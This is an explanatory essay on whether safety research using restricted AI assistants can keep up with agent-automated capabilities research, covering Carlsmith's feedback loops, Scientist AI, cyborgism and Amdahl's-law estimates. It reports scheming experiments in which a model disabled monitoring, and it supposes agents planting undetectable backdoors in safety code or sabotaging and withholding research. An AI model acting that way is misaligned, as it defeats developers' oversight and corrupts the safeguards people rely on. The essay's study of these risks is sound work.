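# Whether safety research with restricted AI assistants can keep pace with capabilities research automated by agents

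## What do restricted assistants and research agents do differently?

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and checking whether they do. Its central part is alignment research, which concerns the goals and dispositions a system picks up in training. The companies that do much of this work also do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able, and they now use AI for both. Researchers disagree about how much independence AI should have in safety research. Some want a restricted assistant, which answers questions or offers drafts while people choose and carry out each step. The alternative is a research agent, which plans, runs and revises research over many steps without anyone approving each one. Critics of restriction object that developers will meanwhile hand capabilities research to such agents, and safety research will fall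 further behind.

Clear cases of each kind of research are easy to find. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) classifies the company's work on making large language models more efficient as capabilities research, and its work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals what it computes, as alignment research.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) serves both safety and capabilities. People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI built a model called InstructGPT this way, and people preferred it to an ordinary model a hundred times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). So a technique for making models follow human intent also made a much better product.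 Safety researchers have long argued over whether RLHF was really safety research, and Anthropic thinks it was. Researchers in both fields also spend most of their time writing training code, running it and interpreting the results.

### One experiment, run twice

Language models are prone to sycophancy, meaning they abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. In a small safety experiment, a researcher might look for a training method that stops a small model from doing this without making it worse at other tasks.

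With a restricted assistant, the researcher first asks for ideas. The assistant returns ten possible methods, and work stops until the researcher has read them and picked one (wait 1). The assistant then drafts the training code, which the researcher has to read and correct (wait 2) before starting the run (wait 3). Training takes half an hour. If it finishes at seven in the evening, work stops until somebody comes in and collects the scores (wait 4). The assistant can suggest why the model improved on one test and got worse on another, but the researcher must decide which explanation to believe (wait 5), and then whether to refine the method, drop it or try it on a larger model (wait 6). The researcher then asks for the next idea.

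Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave almost exactly this task to research agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. People first chose sycophancy and nine other failures, checked the tests that would measure them, and wrote the rules. Four agents then surveyed the literature, and five more worked in parallel. Each of the five read the survey, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the top one as a short paper before it had any results. A separate copy of Claude inspected the code for rule-breaking, such as training on the test data. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, an evaluation program scored the model, and the score went onto a leaderboard that all the agents read before their next proposal. Every round started a fresh session, with a memory file recording what the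 agent had already tried. The loop continued until the scores levelled off, for up to 48 hours.

No person has to act inside that loop. For each failure, the agents' best result was one of roughly 150 scored methods. At six waits per method, a search of the same size with a restricted assistant would have waited for a person about 900 times. A researcher would reduce that number by batching questions and running experiments in parallel, but each batch would still have to wait for a person.

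People still decide what counts as success. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can measure, and they distinguished these from hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Much alignment research is hard to supervise in this sense.

### What a restriction can restrict

An AI can be restricted in what it can do or in how long it runs before a person checks its work. It may be limited to producing text, to writing code without running it, or to running code on a machine cut off from the internet. An assistant that answers one question works alone for seconds or minutes, while the sycophancy agents worked alone for up to two days.

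Developers have to impose limits on a model's goals during training. Most current models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for what they achieve, and a model may learn to pursue goals that nobody specified. A developer could skip reinforcement learning, or design the training so that it favours no outcome in the world over another.

A system can have any of these limits without the others. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a fixed compute budget and no access to part of the test data, but used an ordinary commercial model with no special limit on its goals. A chatbot that only drafts code has tight limits on action and time, but may run on the same model. The distinction matters for speed because all six waits in the sycophancy experiment come from limits on action and time, and a limit on goals alone causes no waiting.

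### Why restrict an AI that helps with safety?

The main worry is scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as an AI pretending to be aligned while secretly following another agenda. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines it similarly, as a system having goals that differ from what its developers or deployers want and concealing something from human oversight. Ordinary errors and open disobedience are therefore not scheming.

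In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on experiments at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Meinke said that to scheme, a model needs a goal, the ability to pursue it coherently, and situational awareness, which includes understanding that its developers did not intend that goal. In the experiments, Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, disabled monitoring systems. The experimenters had supplied the misaligned goal, so the result shows what the model could do but is little evidence of how often a model would develop such a goal unprompted. OpenAI and Apollo later found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models.

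A schemer would be especially dangerous in safety research, because that research produces the safeguards for the next system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that proposes code with back doors its human colleagues cannot detect. Limits on action help less here, because an assistant that can only write text can still write that code, and the researcher will install it. Some proposals therefore target the AI's goals directly.

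### The plan to automate alignment research

The proposals for restriction oppose OpenAI's August 2022 plan to train AI systems with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. The plan assumed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could move from doing research to reviewing it and eventually hand over almost all of the intellectual labour. OpenAI argued that the system would need only human-level ability in the relevant fields and would not need unrestricted internet access. It also conceded that even the least capable AI able to help might be too dangerous without proper alignment, in which case the plan would not get started.

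Jan Leike, who co-wrote the plan, called the goal an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product of software start-ups. Carlsmith later used the phrase in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* to mean safely automating alignment research at or above the level of the best human experts.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to date. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. To test its methods, it would also deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its tests detected them.

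The team lasted less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and that OpenAI moved the work into its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the 20% commitment, and five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's account.

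The goal of building an automated alignment researcher has broadened into building an automated AI researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards having one by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. This work is part of the pursuit of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Some people hope it will also produce a breakthrough in alignment.

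### Cyborgism

Cyborgism, a 2023 proposal, was a response to OpenAI's original plan. Its proponents agreed that AI should speed up alignment research but did not want to outsource the research to it. They wanted a person to work very closely with a base model, a language model trained to continue text, with no further training from human feedback. In their view, such a model has no settled preferences to steer its output. It can continue either a physics lecture or a ghost story equally well, so the person has to provide the direction.

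The standard example given by cyborgism's proponents was Loom, a tool that displays text as a branching tree. The base model writes several continuations of a passage, and the person keeps one, prunes the rest, and returns to an earlier fork when the text goes off course. Cyborgism uses all three limits: the model only writes, it never writes for long without a person choosing, and it hasn't had the training that tends to instil goals. In the sycophancy experiment, work would have to wait for the researcher to choose, perhaps dozens of times before they settled on a single method. The proponents hoped this would produce better ideas that neither the person nor the model would reach alone.

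Advocates of restricted assistants acknowledged that they had few results to show. Most of their evidence was anecdotal, and one of them reported that about six months of intensive work with GPT-3 had given little direct help with alignment research, though it had taught a good deal about how such models behave. They also recognized that usefulness and agency tend to grow together. An assistant can become more useful by taking over decisions from its user, much as a missile becomes more accurate when it can correct its own course. For example, recordings of a skilled person pruning Loom's tree of model outputs would be excellent training data for a system that prunes the tree itself.

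### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, wants to build the restriction into the system's training. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Their Scientist AI would have intelligence but almost no means of acting and no goals. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to assign a probability to the answer to a question. It keeps no memory between questions, so it can't accumulate anything from which to form a plan.

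Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave the idea a mathematical form. The predictor Q receives a statement y and a context x, and training should bring its output close to

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D),

the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to y after starting from a fixed prior and updating on the dataset D. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* offers a simple case: given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the predictor might return 0.05.

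Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor treats human lies and ambitions as facts to explain and has no reason to imitate them. The second feature is consequence-invariance, which means that the training signal never depends on what happens in the world after the predictor answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer playing for Brazil who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. A predictor might learn to do the same if it were rewarded for forecasts it could influence, but training only on a fixed dataset provides no such reward.

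A separate program decides whether to release an answer. It asks the predictor how likely harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise, and withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm | answer) − log-odds(harm | no answer) > α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose a user asks whether a certain recipe would yield a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance of harm at 30% with an answer and 1% without. The odds of harm rise about 42-fold, and the user gets no prediction.

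One of the system's main purposes is to help with safety research. Bengio and colleagues want to ask it whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so how. It would also propose experiments, favouring those likely to distinguish best between rival theories, and people would carry them out or simulate them. The sycophancy researcher would get a probability of success for each of the ten methods and perhaps waste fewer runs, but would still face all six waits.

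So far the case for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. They list the requirements for an algorithm that sorts claims from facts but do not supply one, and they leave out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. Money is another obstacle. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million in philanthropic funds, but a full frontier-scale model would need billions.

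Bengio also doesn't intend the system to remain a pure predictor. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that month, he acknowledged that there is demand for agents and explained how to turn the predictor into one, by using it to estimate the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choosing actions accordingly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists such agentic extensions among the group's current research. A program that queried the predictor for which experiment to try, ran it and fed back the result would remove most of the six waits, and would differ from a research agent only in its training. Bengio expects similar mathematics to cover that agent, but the 2026 proof covers only the predictor.

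## Why might restricted safety research fall behind?

A researcher who has to approve every step an AI assistant takes can try only as many ideas as they have time to review. If colleagues at the same company let agents run capabilities experiments day and night, the company's models may improve faster than its knowledge of how to make them safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes this worry in a series of essays on solving the alignment problem.

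### Two levels and two loops

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) compares two levels of capability for each AI developer. The capability frontier is the most capable AI system the developer has built, and the safety range extends up to the most capable system it knows how to build and use safely. A developer avoids losing control of its systems by keeping the frontier within the safety range, and anyone who wants superintelligence has to do this at every level of capability along the way.

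Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers' heat lamp, which melts the slime harmlessly, represents safety progress, the work that extends the safety range. Their weak torch represents risk evaluation, the work of locating the frontier and the range. The explorers also need to be able to stand still until the lamp has cleared the way. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint, where developers deliberately hold back the frontier for the sake of safety.

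AI labour can raise both levels. In the capability feedback loop, AI helps to build a more capable AI, which then does better research on its successor. In the safety feedback loop, a developer assigns safety research to an AI it can use safely. The results extend the safety range, so the developer can safely use a more capable AI for the next round. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop will either outpace the capability loop or help people restrain it. He includes work beyond alignment research in the safety loop, such as using AI to harden computer networks against a rogue system, forecast risks, or help governments check that others are keeping an agreement.

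A developer in a hurry can use any AI that produces results for capabilities research, whereas safety research can use only AI that the developer can use safely. Carlsmith also points out that if developers stop building more capable systems, safety researchers stop getting better AI assistants.

### The argument

Limiting AI to a restricted assistant in safety research weakens the safety loop and leaves the capability loop alone. The objection to restriction then goes as follows:

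1. Research agents will make capabilities research much faster.
2. Safety research with restricted assistants will still move at the pace of the people who choose and carry out its steps.
3. Making much more capable systems safe will take a great deal of further research.
4. Nobody will hold back the capability frontier for long enough to get that research done.
5. So the frontier will pass the safety range, and developers will have systems they cannot control.

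Carlsmith's version of the argument is about safety research that depends on "slow, scarce humans". A restricted assistant saves those humans time, but by Amdahl's law, the steps they still do themselves limit how much faster the research as a whole can go.

The objection does not apply to agents restricted only in their goals. Such an agent, like the one Bengio hopes to build from his predictor, could work overnight just as other agents can.

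People could also stay involved if the restriction were lifted. Carlsmith distinguishes automated alignment research from "hand-off", in which people no longer do anything meaningful to ensure that the research is safe or good. Short of hand-off, agents could work without pausing while people read the results as they arrive and step in when they find a problem. This would remove the waits and keep some human checking, but a reviewer who fell behind would find problems only after the agents had built on them.

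How soon AI capabilities outgrow known safety methods also depends on how far ahead those methods are at the start. Slow safety research could still finish in time if developers already had methods that would work on systems much more capable than any they had built.

### What if the problem is easy, or there is plenty of time?

Carlsmith expects disaster only if safety requires more than a small amount of labour and developers show no significant restraint. The amount of labour required depends on what he calls the problem profile, meaning the technical facts that nobody can choose, such as which kinds of training produce scheming.

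Some researchers now think little safety research remains to be done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If they are right, a developer loses little by restricting its assistants, because little research is left to delay. But 5% is still a very large chance of extinction, and the article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

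The essay *How hard a problem is alignment?* tries to measure the work in person-years. It estimates that AI safety needs more work than developing the steam engine did and probably less than the Apollo programme, and guesses that the field has done 10–20% of it. On that estimate, safety research will not finish before superintelligence arrives, even though the author has grown more optimistic over the past five years. The author is still uneasy about letting advanced AI align itself unsupervised, and would prefer to more than double the field's growth rate and buy time if possible. So someone can accept that safety research needs a lot of labour and still look first to people to supply it. But training people takes years, whereas a company can start another thousand agents as soon as it has the chips.

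The problem could also be too hard for agents to solve. Carlsmith allows that even unlimited research at the level of the best human experts might not make superintelligence safe. In that case, lifting the restrictions on agents would not solve the problem, although their experiments might produce evidence that persuades people to stop. The case against restriction is therefore strongest if people cannot solve the problem in the time available without agents but can with them.

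Safety researchers could gain time if technical progress is slow or if developers deliberately hold back. A long enough global pause would let people do the research at their own pace. Carlsmith doubts that governments and companies will manage such a pause, and this is a large part of why he wants automated alignment research. A pause would also have to cover every developer near the frontier, because each has its own capability frontier and safety range, and one company's caution cannot protect the world from a careless rival.

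Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the extra time gained by slowing or pausing development would remain valuable even if people handed nearly all alignment research to AI. He thinks a pause would probably be most useful once AI can transform safety research but cannot yet overpower people. So both restricted and automated safety research need extra time, but restricted research needs more.

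### The charge of "reverse d/acc"

Carlsmith has a second, more general complaint about leaving AI labour out of safety research. It draws on d/acc, an idea put forward in 2023 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin wants society to speed up protective technologies, such as better vaccines and software that is harder to hack, relative to dangerous ones.

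Carlsmith expects AI to become the main source of productivity across the economy. If every other industry used it and safety researchers did not, society would be slowing its protective work relative to everything else, which he calls "reverse d/acc".

The charge fits a complete refusal of AI labour better than it fits restricted assistants. A safety researcher who gets ten ideas and a draft of the code from an assistant is using AI labour, though less than a colleague in capabilities research. The charge still applies in a weaker form, because safety research would fall behind if assistants made it twice as fast while agents made capabilities research ten times as fast. The charge also depends on safety research by agents being protective. Buterin's principle gives no reason to hurry a defence that might not work, and the two sides disagree partly over whether such research works.

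### Must people make the breakthrough first?

Others reject Carlsmith's plan because they think AI cannot help much, or cannot help safely, until people have made basic progress on alignment themselves. In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues call the plan an "ordering error". They argue that a developer needs aligned AI before it can trust AI with alignment research, so a plan to get alignment from AI assumes the problem is already solved. In their view, such plans never specify who does the hard part, or when.

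Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped found the field. They believe that humanity should not even attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability (MIRI, 2024). They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading (running a copy of a person's brain as software), and have the smarter people work on alignment. An enhanced person would start with human motives, whereas developers have to train motives into an AI. Others at MIRI have more hope for present-day research.

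Carlsmith argues that an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to make safe than a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could therefore align the expert-level researcher and then have its help with the rest, and even if they couldn't, they might still be able to align the expert-level researcher. He adds that people expect AI to take over capabilities research gradually, and nobody expects humans to build superintelligence by hand. Alignment research could be automated gradually too. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by the MIRI leaders, describes a similar plan, in which people first build AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive, then direct them to solve the remaining problems.

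This reply shows that the help would be valuable, but not that anyone can get it safely. Leahy and colleagues can accept that aligning an expert-level researcher is easier than aligning a superintelligence and still say that nobody knows how to do it. The main disagreement is about how much easier it is. Carlsmith thinks developers could check much of such a system's work by experiment and remove its opportunities to do harm. Sceptics reply that an AI able to do open-ended conceptual research, which people find hard to check, may already pose many of the dangers they fear from superintelligence.

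The available evidence counts against the claim that AI labour is useless. Chen and colleagues' agents found ways to reduce sycophancy and other failures without anyone first having to solve alignment. But these were failures that public tests can measure. MIRI thinks most of the field's work to date either does not address the core difficulties or assumes them away, so its leaders could accept all of these results without changing their view.

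MIRI's position gives little support to restricted assistants. It agrees with the critics of restriction that alignment research led by people will probably be too slow, and it has grown more pessimistic that such research can succeed unless policy provides more time. But it rejects the assumption that nobody will hold back frontier AI development. Since 2023 it has sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It judged these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. On its website, MIRI now calls for delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary.

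### Does safety research have a feedback loop?

Some critics accept that AI could do useful safety research but deny that this creates a feedback loop comparable to the one in capabilities research. They see no reason to think that AI will speed up safety research as much as capabilities research, or that safety requires less work than capabilities. Commercial incentives also favour capabilities. On this view, each new model widens the gap, and only a halt would give safety research an advantage.

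Capabilities and alignment research get different feedback. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay observes that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, whereas an alignment failure in a powerful enough system might leave nobody able to do so. If these differences are inherent, more effort won't make alignment research as easy to automate as capabilities research.

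A defender of the safety loop answered with a rough estimate for a hypothetical company whose AIs match the best human experts, each run at 50 times human speed, and together do about three million years' worth of human work per year. The company would be running 60,000 copies. If it assigned 20% of them to alignment, each of those 12,000 copies would do more than eight years of work in two months and 25 years in six. Capabilities research would still get four times as much labour, but safety research would have far more than people could supply.

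The calculation assumes that these AIs are aligned well enough to try hard at tasks nobody can easily check. The critic replied that this assumes the point at issue, and the defender himself estimated a 40% or so chance that such systems would scheme by default. The safety loop could be very strong only if developers can trust the first AIs able to drive it. If they cannot, lifting the restriction will not help safety research catch up, and the argument against restricted assistants is much weaker.

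### Are the frontier and the safety range separate?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted the model's single scale of capability as a reasonable simplification but objected that its safety range was unclear. The upper limit could mean the most capable system a company could use safely if it did everything right, which he thinks no company of more than about ten people ever does in a new field. It could also mean the most capable system the company could use safely given its actual habits and internal confusion, which might be much less capable.

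Wentworth also questioned why Carlsmith treats the frontier and the range as two separate quantities. Separating them would make sense if they moved mostly independently, or if most interventions moved only one of them, but he thinks neither is true. One could equally well track their average and the difference between them.

Some research advances both safety and capabilities, as RLHF did. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) goes further and treats safety and alignment as capabilities of an AI system, though it denies that safety will be solved on its own.

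Carlsmith conceded that the two quantities depend on each other, but he still found it natural to think that risk rises with the frontier and that the ability to make AI safe has to keep up. He had already listed many of the model's simplifications in a footnote, including that a developer may know a safe method and choose an unsafe one. He said that more complicated versions had not seemed worth the loss of simplicity.

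The argument about restriction still holds despite this objection, because it depends only on the difference between the two levels. But given Wentworth's point, faster safety research helps only if it extends the safety range by more than it advances the frontier. Suppose a new training method extends the range by two steps and advances the frontier by three. Its inventors could fairly call it safety research, but it would leave the developer one step closer to losing control.

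### The cost of lifting the restriction

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that restriction has a drawback, and using research agents could be worse. A scheming agent might sabotage safety research or withhold its best ideas, and Carlsmith says that developers who find they are relying on schemers should first look for a different plan. He also worries that the promise of automated safety research could give companies an excuse to build dangerous systems.

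Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest agents that aren't scheming could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, because alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise. The developer would then believe that what Carlsmith calls its safety range had grown when it had not, and would no longer see lagging safety research as a reason to hold back frontier development.

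## How large would the gap be?

How much a restriction slows research depends on how much of the work people would still have to do themselves. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be split among many processors, and the same arithmetic applies to research with little change.

Suppose a project takes one year without AI. People must still supply a share h of that year, the human share, and AI gets through the rest k times faster. The human part takes h years as before and the rest takes (1 − h)/k years, so the speedup is

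S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Making the AI faster shrinks only the second term, so S never exceeds 1/h, however large k becomes. If people must supply a fifth of the original time, the project can go at most five times as fast.

In 2023 a commenter on the cyborgism proposal cited Amdahl's law as the reason agents would beat a person steering a base model. Another reader illustrated the law with a cake, which takes half an hour to bake even if a hundred people mix the ingredients very quickly. This reader agreed that AI acting alone would eventually outpace AI steered by people, but said nobody had yet established how far human-steered AI could go, and wanted to build tools that would keep people involved for as long as possible. The commenter answered that it would be very surprising if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%. By Amdahl's formula, that means expecting that people must still supply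 about two-thirds of the original time. Neither of them had measured the human share, which the reader in effect hoped better tools would shrink.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work in general, treating the novel part of a task as the part the person still has to do. More agents do not speed up that part, because the delay comes from one person thinking. The paper also gives the standard counterpoint, Gustafson's law: people can use extra capacity to take on more problems in the same time, instead of finishing one sooner. A safety researcher with a hundred agents could check a known remedy for sycophancy on a hundred models in one night. That would be useful, but it would not bring the next remedy any sooner if the researcher has to think of it.

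### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let AI do its part of the work 50 times faster than people in both fields. Safety researchers use restricted assistants and still supply 40% of the original time, while capabilities researchers use agents and supply 5%. Then

safety research: 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/50) ≈ 2.4
capabilities research: 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/50) ≈ 14.5.

Better AI would widen the gap. If k rose from 50 to 500, safety research would go from 2.4 to 2.5 times its unaided pace, and capabilities research from 14.5 to about 19.

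The formula also explains why a company that has automated most of its research will want to automate the rest. Cutting the human share from 40% to 30% raises the speedup from 2.4 to 3.2, but cutting it from 15% to 5% raises it from 6 to 14.5. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) makes this point about AI companies: each step of automation gains more than the last, so a company that holds back gives up more and more. The paper cites Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing all of that waiting would make those sessions five times as fast.

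People are not the only thing research waits for, however. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* conceded that even AI able to do everything human scientists do might have to wait for the results of real-world experiments. In AI research, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. So suppose that a quarter of the original time in capabilities research goes on waiting for experiments that no amount of AI labour can hasten. People still supply 5%, and AI speeds up only the remaining 70%:

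1 / (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.70/50) ≈ 3.2.

Waiting used to take a quarter of the time and now takes about four-fifths. Capabilities research is still faster than safety research, but by a third rather than a factor of six.

That comparison overstates the speedup for safety research because it leaves out the time safety researchers also spend waiting for experiments. If waiting takes up a quarter of their original research time, and the assistant speeds up only 35% of the total, the speedup drops from 2.4 to 1.5.

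### From speeds to a deadline

Let M be the lead of safety work, meaning how far existing safety knowledge exceeds what today's most capable systems require, measured in years of research without AI. In Carlsmith's terms, M is the distance between the frontier and the safety range. Let r be the amount of safety work that each unit of capabilities progress requires. If r = 1, each year of unaided capabilities research requires a year of unaided safety research.

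With AI, a calendar year of capabilities research yields c years' worth of progress and creates a need for rc years' worth of safety work. Safety researchers get through s years' worth. The lead therefore shrinks by rc − s each year, and it lasts

M / (rc − s) years.

If s is at least as large as rc, the lead never runs out. For instance, with no AI in either field and r = 1, a two-year lead would stay at two years. The table shows how long the same lead lasts at the speeds in the worked example, with safety research at 2.4 times its unaided pace throughout.

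| Safety work needed per unit of capabilities progress (r) | Capabilities research at 14.5× (no waiting for experiments) | Capabilities research at 3.2× (a quarter of original time spent waiting) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 months | never runs out |
| 1 | 2 months | over two and a half years |
| 2 | 4 weeks | 6 months |

If safety research also has to wait for its experiments, the figure of over two and a half years falls to about 14 months. A longer initial lead would last only proportionally longer. At 14.5×, a four-year lead would last four months.

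Nobody has good values to put into the formula. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that the existing data, which come mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The quantity r is even harder to estimate, because researchers disagree about whether much safety work is left to do.

The formula also leaves out hiring, among other things that could change the result. If the safety field doubled its staff, and people could divide the human part of the work perfectly between them, safety research would reach 4.7 times its original pace. That would extend the two-month deadline by only about two weeks if capabilities research ran at 14.5×, but it would remove the deadline if capabilities research ran at 3.2×. Real teams would gain less because the work of keeping everyone informed grows roughly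 with the square of the number of people, which software engineers know as Brooks's law.

Diminishing returns would slow both fields. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, and agents working in parallel may duplicate one another's work, so a field with fifty times the labour does not make fifty times the progress. It is unclear which field would slow more.

There is also no reason for r to stay constant. It could rise if more capable systems became better at hiding their faults, so that each advance needed more checking than the last. It could also fall if safety methods carried over to more capable systems. A method that worked on systems of any capability would reduce r to zero, and the speed of capabilities research would then no longer matter for safety.

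Finally, some safety work requires a frontier model to study. Researchers cannot, for example, examine a form of deception that no model can yet carry out. They therefore cannot build up part of the lead in advance, and if the frontier moves every few weeks, each model will be out of date before a slow field has finished studying it. Faster capabilities research does supply better models to study and better assistants, but a restricted field can take only limited advantage of them.

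### Could the speed keep rising?

The formula treats c as a constant, but the capability feedback loop that Carlsmith describes would raise it. If developers could sustain this loop by improving software alone, on the chips they already have, c would keep rising. Researchers call this scenario a software-driven intelligence explosion, and much of their disagreement about it concerns compute. Agents can produce ideas for better algorithms very quickly, but testing those ideas requires chips.

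Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out how fast progress could become if nothing of this kind got in the way. Chan works at GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, and the co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from full automation, when AI does all the research. Progress after that depends on the returns to research effort, roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Progress accelerates if this figure is above 1, because each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and fades if it is below 1.

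Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from the doubling time of 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is at least ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

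The returns are much less certain than this calculation suggests. The 90% interval extends below 1 for two of the three subfields. The data also come from years in which compute was growing rapidly, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on having more chips, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which also contains a less favourable calculation based on inputs at AI companies. That calculation gives compute two-thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1.

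### The dispute over compute

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is compute, L is the amount of thinking done by people and AI together, and Y is the pace of software progress, all measured relative to today. The exponent ρ describes how well thinking can substitute for compute. When ρ is negative and K stays at 1, Y has an upper limit, however large L becomes. Sceptics use a value of −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its current pace. Published estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15.

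The first column of results below shows the ceiling. The other two apply the formula to the worked example's labour speedup of 14.5 and to the kind of vast AI workforce an explosion would eventually produce.

| ρ | Highest possible pace | Pace with 14.5 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 1.9× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× | 2.7× | 5.5× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 3.2× | 20× |
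| −0.1 | about 1,000× | 3.5× | 66× |
| 0 | no limit | 3.8× | 316× |

With 14.5 times the labour, changing ρ from −0.2 to 0 makes little difference. The pace in every row is far below 14.5× because compute has half the weight in the formula and does not grow. Equal weights are only a convenient assumption, but under them the two-month deadline looks extreme. At a pace of 3.8×, the two-year lead would last about 17 months, or 11 if compute limited safety research in the same way. The value of ρ becomes decisive later, when labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

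Forethought puts ρ for AI research most likely between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates from the rest of the economy. Those economy-wide estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than having cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one than if they all matched its median one. AI researchers can also adapt to scarce compute in ways a factory cannot, by running smaller experiments or stopping failing ones early. Forethought therefore finds a ceiling below ten times the present pace implausible, though it bases this judgement on conversations with researchers, not on measurement.

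A commenter on the article found a deeper problem with the sceptics' use of the formula. If the world had today's computers but only one slow researcher, the sceptics could set that researcher's pace at 1, apply the same value of ρ, and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make only a few times as much progress. The real AI industry has surely done better than that already. The formula gives a low ceiling only if compute and labour are in balance when the measurement is made, and compute has grown much faster than labour for over a decade. This is a good reason to distrust any precise ceiling, though the true ceiling could still be low.

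### What the companies' own choices reveal

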